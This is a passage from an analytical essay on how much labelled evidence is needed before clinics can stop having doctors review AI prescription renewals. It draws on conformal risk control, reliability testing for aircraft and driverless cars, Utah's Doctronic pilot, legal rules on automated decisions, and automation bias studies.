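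An experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* shows the same spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate software that outlines polyps in the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of a polyp it could miss. They repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the software missed more than 10% in about 45% of the repetitions.

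A company that calibrates separate systems for hundreds of clinics might accept a guarantee that holds on average across calibration sets, since its total number of mistakes depends on that average. A clinic that calibrates once and uses the cutoff for a year has more reason to want a guarantee for its own calibration set, and so does its regulator.

### One per cent of which cases?

A 1% limit on cases that are "released and wrong" is easy to misread, because it is a percentage of all cases, including those not released. Suppose the clinics receive 1,000 renewals, release 200 and get ten of those wrong. They have met the limit, since ten is 1% of 1,000, but 5% of the released renewals are wrong.

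The clinics could meet the limit even if the AI's confidence did nothing to predict its failures. If the system fails on 5% of renewals, the clinics could release one in five at random, and the released failures would make up only 1% of all renewals. Patients with released renewals would be no safer than if the clinics had ended review for everyone. If the clinics expect to release a fifth of renewals and want only 1% of those to fail, they have to set α at 0.2%, which raises the minimum from 99 labelled cases to 499.

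They can't simply put the failure rate among released cases into the conformal formula, because that rate can fall when the cutoff falls. In the table above, lowering the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.90 changes the rate from seven failures in 1,200 to eight in 1,500. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends Learn then Test for this reason. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise with the cutoff, the true average can be almost as high as the worst possible loss, whatever the limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to some of these losses, provided the procedure is stable, which roughly means that no single case in the calibration set affects the result much.

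The method of Gibbs and colleagues limits another figure, the share of the AI's mistakes that nobody checks. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which tests automated legal decisions, reports this share separately from accuracy on the decisions the system issues alone. If the AI got 50 of the clinics' 1,000 renewals wrong and ten of those were released, the error rate for the same release would be 1%, 5% or 20%, depending on the measure. A contract that promises "99% reliability" should specify which measure it uses.

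The clinics can also overestimate how much evidence they have. Only labelled cases above the cutoff count towards estimating the failure rate among released cases. If 30% of renewals are above it, doctors must label about 1,000 to get 299 usable cases. The other 700 may help the engineers a lot, but they don't show how often the AI is wrong when it is confident. If the clinics fix the cutoff in advance, they can ask doctors to label only the confident cases, but this saves the doctors no work while they are reviewing every renewal anyway.

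*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system for finding faults on industrial surfaces. Of 270 test images, only 33 cleared the system's confidence cutoff of 0.90, and it got all 33 right. The paper reports 100% accuracy for these images, with a 95% interval that starts at 89.43%. The failure rate on such images could still be over 10%, because only 33 of the 270 test images count towards the estimate.

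To get a guarantee for every drug group, the clinics would have to calibrate each one separately, as *A Gentle Introduction* explains. This would increase the work again, to about 9,000 labels for nine drug groups with 30% coverage in each. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) covers group-level guarantees for language models.

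### Tests on language models

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested this approach on language models that judge other models' writing. A judge reads two summaries of the same text and tries to pick the one people would prefer. The researchers wanted its answers to match the majority of human annotators at least 90% of the time, and they aimed for 90% confidence in meeting that target. They set the cutoffs with 500 labelled cases, using the exact upper bound and testing from the highest cutoff down. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data.

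| Method | Coverage | How often it met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| Accept answers in which GPT-4 reports at least 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Use the lowest cutoff at which GPT-4 met the target on the 500 cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Use upper bounds and test in a fixed order, with three models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second method, which an engineer might naturally use, failed more than half the time. The correction reduced coverage by only two percentage points, although the comparison isn't exact because the last method also used several models. That method started with a small, cheap model and passed a case to a stronger one only when the first model's confidence was low. The two cheaper models gave more than half of its answers. In a second experiment, on chatbot conversations, the method covered 63.2% of cases and met its target of 85% agreement in 91.0% of the repetitions.

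The withheld cases also seem to have been harder for people. On the chatbot conversations, about 82% of human annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the system withheld, compared with about 90% on the cases it decided. This supports the idea that, with a good confidence score, the cases left for people are the ones that need judgment.

These targets are much looser than a clinic's would be. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% requires only 22 cases above the cutoff without a failure, compared with 299 to show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%.

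More recent studies report similar coverage when the confidence score is good. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) trains a separate component to estimate whether an AI agent's answer is right. At a suitable cutoff, the agent could handle 62% of the work with 95% accuracy. When a language model scored the answers instead, the agent could handle only 0.5% of the work at that accuracy. A cutoff chosen without a margin can also miss its target. With another scoring method in the same study, a cutoff chosen for 97% accuracy achieved 94.2% on new data, so the agent made nearly twice as many mistakes as planned. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) avoids this by choosing the cutoff from an upper bound on the error rate, as Jung and colleagues do.

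How much a system can release may depend more on the task than on the statistics. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) asked small language models to check their own answers and used the result as a confidence score. This raised the share of science questions that one model could answer at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. The gains were much smaller on questions designed to attract common misconceptions, and one of the models couldn't answer a useful share of those at a low error rate.

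### When the AI is confidently wrong

Critics object that language models often state high confidence in wrong answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna, a language model, multiple-choice legal questions. In some questions none of the answers was right, and the model should have declined to choose. It chose an answer in 60% of these questions, with an average confidence of 91%. A clinic that released every decision with a stated confidence of 90% or more would be relying on a very poor guide to whether those decisions were right.

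This is a strong argument against trusting the stated number, but a weaker one against a cutoff tested on labelled cases. If the AI is often confidently wrong, doctors will find failures above every cutoff, the upper bounds will be too high, and the clinics will release nothing. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that a cutoff of 90% removed many of the model's wrong choices, but notes that finding such a cutoff requires labelled data. The guarantee in *Learn then Test* doesn't depend on how the score works. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, a misleading score means the clinics can release fewer cases, but it doesn't make releasing them less safe.

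The clinics can also base the score on doctors' verdicts instead of the AI's own confidence. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) does this for a language model that uses cancer patients' treatment histories to identify when one course of treatment ended and the next began. The method groups similar decisions and counts how often clinicians overturned the model in each group. A group's estimate starts close to a broader average and moves towards the group's own rate as clinicians check more of its decisions. For prescription renewals, this method could give low confidence to a type of request on which doctors often overrule the AI, even when the AI's own confidence is high.

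Some confident mistakes will still get through, because a 1% limit permits them, and they are harder to find after release. Doctors keep reading the uncertain cases, but those labels don't measure the failure rate among the confident ones, so the clinics also need to audit a sample of the released cases. If they handle 1,000 renewals a month, release 45% and audit 5% of those, doctors will check 22 or 23 confident renewals a month and take more than a year to collect another 299.

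### Cervical smears and chest X-rays

Medical laboratories were skipping human review of high-confidence cases long before language models existed. In 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that examines cervical smears for signs of cancer, as a primary screener. It ranked slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells, and laboratories could leave the lowest-scoring slides, up to a quarter of the total, unread by humans. The approval limited the share of slides that could go unread, but not the failure rate among them. A system that ranked slides poorly could meet that limit as easily as one that ranked them well, so safety depended on the trials before approval.

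AutoPap later became FocalPoint, which the medical-equipment company Becton Dickinson acquired in 2006. Its original use has become less important because countries including Australia, the Netherlands and England now test first for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Laboratories there mainly read smears from women who have the virus. These smears are more likely to be abnormal, so a machine can safely clear fewer of them.

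Chest X-rays are the best-known current example. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, received European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which can issue a report without a radiologist if it is confident that an X-ray is normal. Radiologists read all the others. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested an autonomous reporting tool on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and the AI held back 1,090 of these (99.1%). It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which is 7.8% of all the X-rays.

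The 99.1% figure is a share of the abnormal X-rays, not of the X-rays that would go unread. Of the 130 X-rays the AI cleared, ten (7.7%) were abnormal. Only one of the ten had a critical finding, but with one critical miss in 130, the upper bound on the rate of critical misses is about 3.6%. Radiologists also missed abnormal X-rays, identifying only about 72% of them in their original reports. The failure rate among cleared X-rays would be lower where most patients are healthy. If only 20% of X-rays were abnormal and the AI cleared the same shares of normal and abnormal X-rays as before, about 0.8% of those it cleared would be abnormal.

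European certification permits hospitals to use such a tool, but most still have a radiologist read every chest X-ray. As of 2025, the FDA had not authorised any product to report chest X-rays without a radiologist.

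## The case that no count is enough

Some critics think that no amount of evidence could justify ending human review. Hospitals that still have a radiologist read every chest X-ray don't necessarily agree, since they may only be waiting for more evidence. The critics' first argument is that the acceptable rate of the worst failures is so low that nobody could collect enough labelled cases to show that an AI meets it. Their second is that reviewers do more than catch errors, so even an AI that made no errors would not do everything they do.

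### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft designers faced the statistical problem when they put software in charge of flight controls. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

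They then asked how long testers would have to watch the software to believe the figure. If it has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and the testers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Before testers could give the same odds for a billion hours, they would have to observe a billion hours without failure, which would take one copy about 114,000 years.

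Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait about 114 years for the first failure. To distinguish this system reliably from one ten times more likely to fail, they would need about 342 years.

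The best-known calculation of this kind is about driverless cars. Americans die on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, put this rate into the same zero-failure formula that gives the clinics 299 cases:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a death. To have an 80% chance of showing that cars 20% safer than human drivers really are safer, a company would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

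Littlewood and Strigini calculated an even chance of future success, and Butler and Finelli calculated an average wait, so their figures are not 95% bounds. But in all three, as in the clinics' test, demonstrating a rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing. The table applies the zero-failure formula to each rate and to an invented limit of one fatal mistake per million prescription renewals.

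| Failure | Tolerable rate | Needed without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported car crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 1 month with 100 cars |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months with 100 cars |
| Road death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| Catastrophic software failure in flight | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years with 1,000 copies |
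| Fatal prescription renewal | 1 per million renewals | 3 million renewals | 250 years at 1,000 a month |

The table supports a narrower claim than "no count is enough". A company can test for crashes and injuries in a few months. Only the bottom three rows are beyond what a small fleet or a group of clinics could test.

One company can now reach even the figure for road deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered more than 220 million miles without a driver by its March 2026 safety update, according to EVwire (2026). It was adding over 4 million a week, so it probably passed 275 million that summer. Over the first 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. That figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. A single death would also raise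 the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

All of those miles came after Waymo had taken the human driver out of the car. Most of the evidence about very rare failures can come only after release, which is too late to inform the decision to release. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argued that even if engineers built aircraft software this reliable, they wouldn't know it until people had used it for a very long time.

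### Faster tests and second opinions

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that work slowly but can be tested quickly. A system that handles one request a day in service, but needs only a tenth of a second for each in a test, could meet the flight requirement after about 1.3 years of testing. The exception seems to fit prescription renewals, since the clinics could run millions of old requests through the AI in a few days, but somebody would still have to decide whether each answer was right. If a doctor needs five minutes per request, checking three million would take about 125 working years.

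Computers have become much faster since 1993, and testers can now simulate far more. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has eased the problem. They add that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the standard for judging the answers is correct.

Engineers also hoped to build a very reliable system out of several ordinary ones. If an AI gets one renewal in 1,000 wrong and a second AI misses one in 1,000 of those errors, only one renewal in a million would be wrong and go uncaught, provided the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood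 and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are hard for every program. Doctronic uses a second language model to check its AI's conversations, and a muddled medical record could easily mislead both.

### Starting from what people already know

A prior can reduce the number of cases needed, but when doctors find few or no failures, the result depends heavily on which prior officials choose. In conservative Bayesian inference, officials state only what they can justify, such as 90% confidence that a system fails in at most 0.1% of cases. Many priors fit that statement, so statisticians use the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains.

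The calculation is short in the simplest case. Let p be the tolerable failure rate, ε a lower rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ the officials' confidence, before any testing, that the engineers achieved it. The most pessimistic prior assumes that a good system fails at exactly the rate ε, so that it has the hardest time producing a clean record, and that a bad one fails just over p, so that it has the easiest. After n cases without a failure, the officials can be confident that the system is good enough to the degree

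θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ at 90%, ε at 0.1% and p at 1%, the guaranteed confidence reaches 95% after 83 clean cases, compared with 299 for the clinics' original test. But if the officials are 90% confident only that the failure rate is at most 1%, then ε equals p and the powers cancel. Their guaranteed confidence then stays at 90% however many clean cases they see. Under this method, clean cases can raise it only if the officials already have some reason to believe that the failure rate is below 1%.

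For very rare failures, the savings aren't large enough. If the clinics tolerate one fatal renewal in a million and start out 90% confident that the true rate is at most one in ten million, they need about 830,000 clean cases instead of three million. At 1,000 renewals a month, collecting them would take 69 years. Starting with more confidence would lower the number, but then the test would contribute little to the result. Littlewood and Strigini found the same with an ordinary prior. To expect a million hours without failure after testing for 1,000 hours, people essentially have to expect a million before the test.

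*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing that driverless cars need to a feasible amount. Its method requires every test to use the same version of the software, which Doctronic's agreement doesn't require.

A clean record can also become less convincing as it grows. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the usual assumption that test results are independent of each other. If testers doubt that assumption, a long enough run without failures lowers the confidence they can claim, because an unreliable system whose results tend to repeat could produce the same run. A few isolated failures can restore their confidence, since they suggest that results don't simply repeat. For the clinics, 5,000 clean renewals from the same few hundred healthy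 patients would deserve some suspicion.

### Several grounds at once

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation often defend a system with a safety case, a written argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. The clinics' safety case might combine their labelled cases, a proof that ordinary software blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, and the pharmacist's check. If one kind of evidence proved weak, the others would still give the argument some support.

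Several safeguards together often give less assurance than they seem to, because they can fail together. For example, an out-of-date pharmacy record could lead the AI to make an error that passes the maximum-dose rule and looks normal to the pharmacist. A good history is also weaker evidence than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini's first paper gives a formula for this. If a company's last eight systems all met a requirement and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth will meet it is 9/10. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good history with a long test without failures increases confidence, but not dramatically.

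Neither of them thinks this makes numbers useless. In 2011 they explained that they had meant the limit on how reliable software can be proved to be depends on the system and the evidence. They complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. When the evidence falls short, they wrote, people can refuse to use the system or openly accept a less demanding requirement, at least for its first years. Accepting a less demanding requirement is a political decision that engineers cannot make for them.

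### Making the worst failure tolerable

Officials can also add safeguards so that no failure of the AI is catastrophic. Britain's nuclear regulator took this approach when it told plant designers, in its guidelines, never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 uses. If a plant needed more protection, its designers had to add separate safety equipment.

Utah did something similar with its list of drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that Doctronic's list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. Before the launch, outside doctors and pharmacists recommended removing several more, and the company agreed. Without these drugs, a typical mistake should do less harm, so the state can tolerate a higher failure rate and ask for fewer cases.

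The method depends on which drugs are on the list. In the same May memorandum, the office proposed that patients on chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill. It also wanted current laboratory results for patients on three drugs that prevent clots. Those drugs were on a list that was meant to exclude drugs that need routine tests. A drug's danger also depends on who takes it. The office notes that some medicines can harm a baby if the patient becomes pregnant, and that failing kidneys affect the safety of several common ones. To make the worst outcome tolerable, the state would have to narrow the group of patients as well as the list of drugs.

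The statistical argument is also a weak defence of mandatory review, because the same formula applies to doctors. Nobody has shown that renewals read by a doctor cause fewer than one death in a million. Kalra and Paddock could compare self-driving cars with human drivers, whose record covers almost three trillion miles a year, but no comparable record exists for prescription renewals. The argument shows that officials can't prove the AI is safe enough against the rarest disasters, but it doesn't show that adding a reviewer makes it safe enough.

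### The medical board's objection

In its letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses safely, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. "There is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization," it added. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion, and wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal before it starts.

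In its letter, the board doesn't give an error rate or number of cases that would satisfy it. But it offers to help find safe ways to use AI in medicine, so it hasn't ruled out every form of release.

The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that it would not suspend the pilot. A doctor was still approving every renewal, it wrote, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". Medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and officials had adopted many of their suggestions. A doctor must also see each patient at regular intervals, in person or by video, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor's review. The department described the board as advisory and invited it to examine the pilot's results. It also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

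*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, describing the state's attitude as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it". He was speaking for himself. The 2026 article also says that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the pilot.

The state's main reason for refusing was that a doctor read every renewal. This answered the demand for immediate suspension, but it will no longer apply once doctors switch to sampling, the step the board most needed the state to defend. The regular visits and the right to ask for a doctor are better answers because both continue after release.

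The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", to stress that the technology should assist doctors rather than replace them. Its chief executive, John Whyte, has doubts about independent AI partly because evidence is lacking, so better evidence could presumably weaken them. The board's claim that every refill calls for clinical judgment is harder to answer with a count of labelled cases.

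### What a reviewer does besides catching errors

A doctor who approves a renewal takes responsibility for it. If she was careless, the patient can complain to the licensing board or sue. Once doctors stop reviewing each renewal, there may be nobody who has accepted this responsibility. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's AI office proposed in May to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals in the pilot. If the company agrees, patients will have someone to sue without a doctor reading every case. The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, already accepts such liability.

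People also want someone to appeal to when a machine refuses them. A doctor must be able to reverse the decision, but she needs to read only the cases where someone objects. A patient who receives the wrong tablets may not know to object, so a right of appeal works better against wrong refusals than against wrong approvals.

The hardest part of human review to replace is noticing things that nobody asked about. A doctor checking an AI's decision to renew an asthma inhaler might see that it is the patient's third in two months and ring to ask why. The AI was right to renew the inhaler, so its failure rate would be the same whether or not the doctor rang.

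Doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, as Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out. With automated renewal, patients could miss that visit even while a doctor reads every decision, because she reads the AI's notes and doesn't see the patient. This is a reason to schedule check-ups separately, as Utah says it requires, but only a weak reason for mandatory review.

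### What the law requires whatever the error rate

European law gives people some rights to human involvement that don't depend on how well a system performs. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives everyone the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision is based on health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European clinic could therefore release renewals automatically for patients who explicitly consent, but it would have to keep someone available to reconsider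 the decisions, however many the system had got right.

Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions on most legal grounds if they tell people about the decisions, offer human intervention and provide a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for health records and other sensitive data, so the change would help a lender more than a clinic.

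Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. This usually leaves room for human review of each decision to end. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The article has no provision for ending this check, whatever the error rate.

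Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the United States, state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, and Utah's agreement waives part of that requirement for the pilot. ABC News reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. The FDA may also have authority over the pilot, since it regulates AI that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the reporter whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

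### What delay and careless review cost

Supporters of release reply that patients are also harmed while they wait for a doctor. Utah's AI office cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary-care provider. New patients there can wait weeks or months for an appointment. The office also argues that much ordinary review is cursory, although it concedes that there is little data on how closely doctors read each request.

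These figures support AI renewals more strongly than they support ending human review of them. Many people who stop taking their tablets can't afford them, forget them or dislike the side effects, and a faster renewal wouldn't help. A patient without a doctor gains most of the benefit as soon as the AI can handle the request, even if a company doctor approves it an hour later. To decide whether review can stop, officials should compare AI renewals with and without it, and count only the harm that the review itself causes.

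That comparison needs figures that nobody has yet published for Utah. Suppose the AI gets five renewals in 1,000 wrong and reviewing doctors catch three of them. Ending review would send three more wrong renewals to patients. Officials would have to know how much harm those three do, and how many of the 1,000 patients run out of tablets or give up on renewing because of the wait for a doctor. They would also have to count the problems doctors notice beyond the renewal, such as a patient asking for a third inhaler in two months.

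The most direct way to find out would be to assign patients at random to have their renewals either approved by a doctor first or sent straight to the pharmacy. A few thousand patients might be enough to compare days without medicine, but comparing serious harm would take far more. If 1% of patients in one group and 1.1% in the other went to hospital because of their medicines, a trial would need more than 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

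## Whether the reviewers' labels are right

Every count described so far depends on doctors' verdicts. The clinics record a success when a doctor approves a wrong renewal and a failure when she objects to a correct one, and neither mistake can be detected from the total. Doctronic's early results give some idea of how much these verdicts can vary.

### Doctronic's first five months

Utah published figures for the pilot's first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons that included complications and a need for new laboratory work, according to TechTarget. Doctors agreed with 69% of the referrals and called the rest overly cautious. If a needless referral counts as a disagreement, the doctors agreed with about 85% of all the AI's decisions:

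0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. If doctors disputed nine of 100 renewals the AI recommended, the upper bound on the true rate of dispute is about 15%. If they disputed 90 of 1,000, it is under 11%.

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed its recommendations. They had some reason to be lenient, but they disputed one recommendation in eleven, so they were not approving everything. In March, Stanford Law School pointed out that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one but has apparently not announced a result. For the later acne pilot, the state arranged outside supervision from the start, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the prescription reviews, HealthDay reports.

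In the disputed 9%, the doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A doctor who asks for a blood test may approve the same renewal the next day, so the share of renewals that were wrong could be well below 9%.

It could also be above 9%, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new heart drug and the pharmacy record doesn't show it, the AI could approve the renewal, and so could a careful doctor who reads the same file. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) evaluates whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's regular provider. Such access would help the reviewers as much as the AI, because they can now spot bad reasoning more easily than a missing fact.

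Agreement also depends on what people compare. In an earlier study by the company, the AI reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases, but its treatment plan matched theirs in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company advertises the treatment figure to patients in Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*. The clinics could also change their own agreement rate by changing the question, because more doctors will say a ninety-day renewal is acceptable than will say they would have chosen it themselves.

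### When doctors disagree with each other

Reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other", according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board. The slides give no figures, but the published results allow a rough estimate.

When a doctor disputed a renewal the AI had recommended, a second doctor reviewed it. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. So out of every 100, the first doctor disputed nine, and the second doctor found about six of those appropriate and about three inappropriate.

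Nobody reported a second reading of the 91 renewals that the first doctor approved. If the two doctors were interchangeable, the second would also have disputed nine of the 100, made up of the three they both disputed and six of those 91. The doctors would then disagree on 12 renewals, six disputed by each alone, and agree on 88. That is close to the 91% rate at which they agreed with the AI, so the state's claim is plausible. The estimate is crude, because the second doctor may have known that a colleague had already objected.

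With these figures, even an ideal AI could not reach a pass mark of 98%. Whenever two doctors give opposite verdicts on a renewal, the AI must disagree with one of them. If that happens on 12 renewals out of 100, the AI disagrees with at least 12 of the 200 verdicts, or 6%, so it can agree with at most 94%. In general, the AI must disagree with the doctors at least half as often as they disagree with each other. It can reach 98% only if the doctors differ on no more than 4% of cases, and 99% only if they differ on no more than 2%.

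Legion Health has to pass both of those marks, and it may do so. Its doctors see similar drugs and stable patients, so they probably disagree with each other less than Doctronic's do. But they could also agree more often because they have all seen the AI's recommendation and tend to go along with it. In that case, the pass mark would be easiest to reach for a company whose doctors read least carefully. Before officials set a mark, they could ask two doctors to judge the same 200 requests separately and measure how often the doctors differ.

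A high rate of agreement between doctors doesn't show that they are right. If most doctors renew a drug without checking kidney function, an AI that does the same will nearly always agree with them. An AI that asks for a kidney test first will agree with them less often, even if the patients are better off.

### From disagreement to failure

The American College of Physicians (2026) made this objection in a June letter to the licensing board. It argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use, and asked for evaluations that also check for clinically significant problems the AI misses.

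Three quantities determine how often doctors disagree with an AI. Let e be its true failure rate, m the share of its failures that reviewers miss, and a the share of its sound decisions that they reject. Reviewers dispute the failures they catch and the sound decisions they wrongly reject, so

observed disagreement = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)a.

Suppose an AI gets 5% of renewals wrong, and its reviewers miss 90% of the failures but never reject a sound decision. The observed disagreement is

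0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.5%.

The AI passes a 99% mark. Another AI gets only 1% wrong. Its reviewers catch half of the failures, but they also reject 2% of sound decisions, perhaps because they would have ordered a test first. The observed disagreement is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 2.5%,

and the AI fails a 98% mark. With samples the size of Legion's, the AI that fails five times as often would pass both stages about 96% of the time. The better one would miss the first mark about three times in four and would almost never pass the second.

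The formula also shows that Doctronic's 9% is, by itself, weak evidence of how often the AI fails. It could come from an AI that never fails, if doctors rejected 9% of sound renewals. It could also come from an AI that gets one renewal in five wrong, if doctors missed 70% of the failures and rejected just under 4% of the sound renewals. Both explanations are extreme, but the published results don't rule out either.

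If the clinics know m and a, they can work backwards to the true failure rate:

e = (observed disagreement − a) / (1 − m − a).

The clinics need more cases when doctors miss failures. If doctors miss half of all failures, a 1% failure rate produces only 0.5% disagreement, so the clinics have to show that disagreement is below 0.5%. The table gives the number of cases they would need, all without an objection, if the tolerable failure rate is 1% and doctors never reject a sound decision.

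| Share of failures that doctors miss | Cases needed without an objection |
|---|---|
| None | 299 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 80% | 1,497 |
| 90% | 2,995 |

Wrong objections damage such a test just as much. If doctors reject 2% of sound renewals, an AI that never fails has about a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 cases without an objection. The clinics would have to allow for some objections or find out which were justified.

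When a doctor and Doctronic's AI disagree about a renewal, the case receives further review and a risk rating based on an established academic scoring method, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that Doctronic supplied these ratings itself. Neither source describes a second review of the renewals on which the doctor and the AI agreed, which is where any missed failures would be.

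### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too much, even when there is enough information to see that it is wrong. The American College of Physicians raised this concern in its letter but offered no data from Utah.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested for this bias. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

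Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the faulty advice lowered scores on each of those by about 23 percentage points. The doctors were free to ignore the model and use ordinary references. The trial was small and used written cases, so the exact loss is uncertain, but the result suggests that training doesn't fully protect doctors from faulty advice.

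An older experiment comes closer to measuring m. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Some of these mistakes would have happened without any suggestion, since the radiologists also chose the wrong category about 20% of the time when the suggestion was right.

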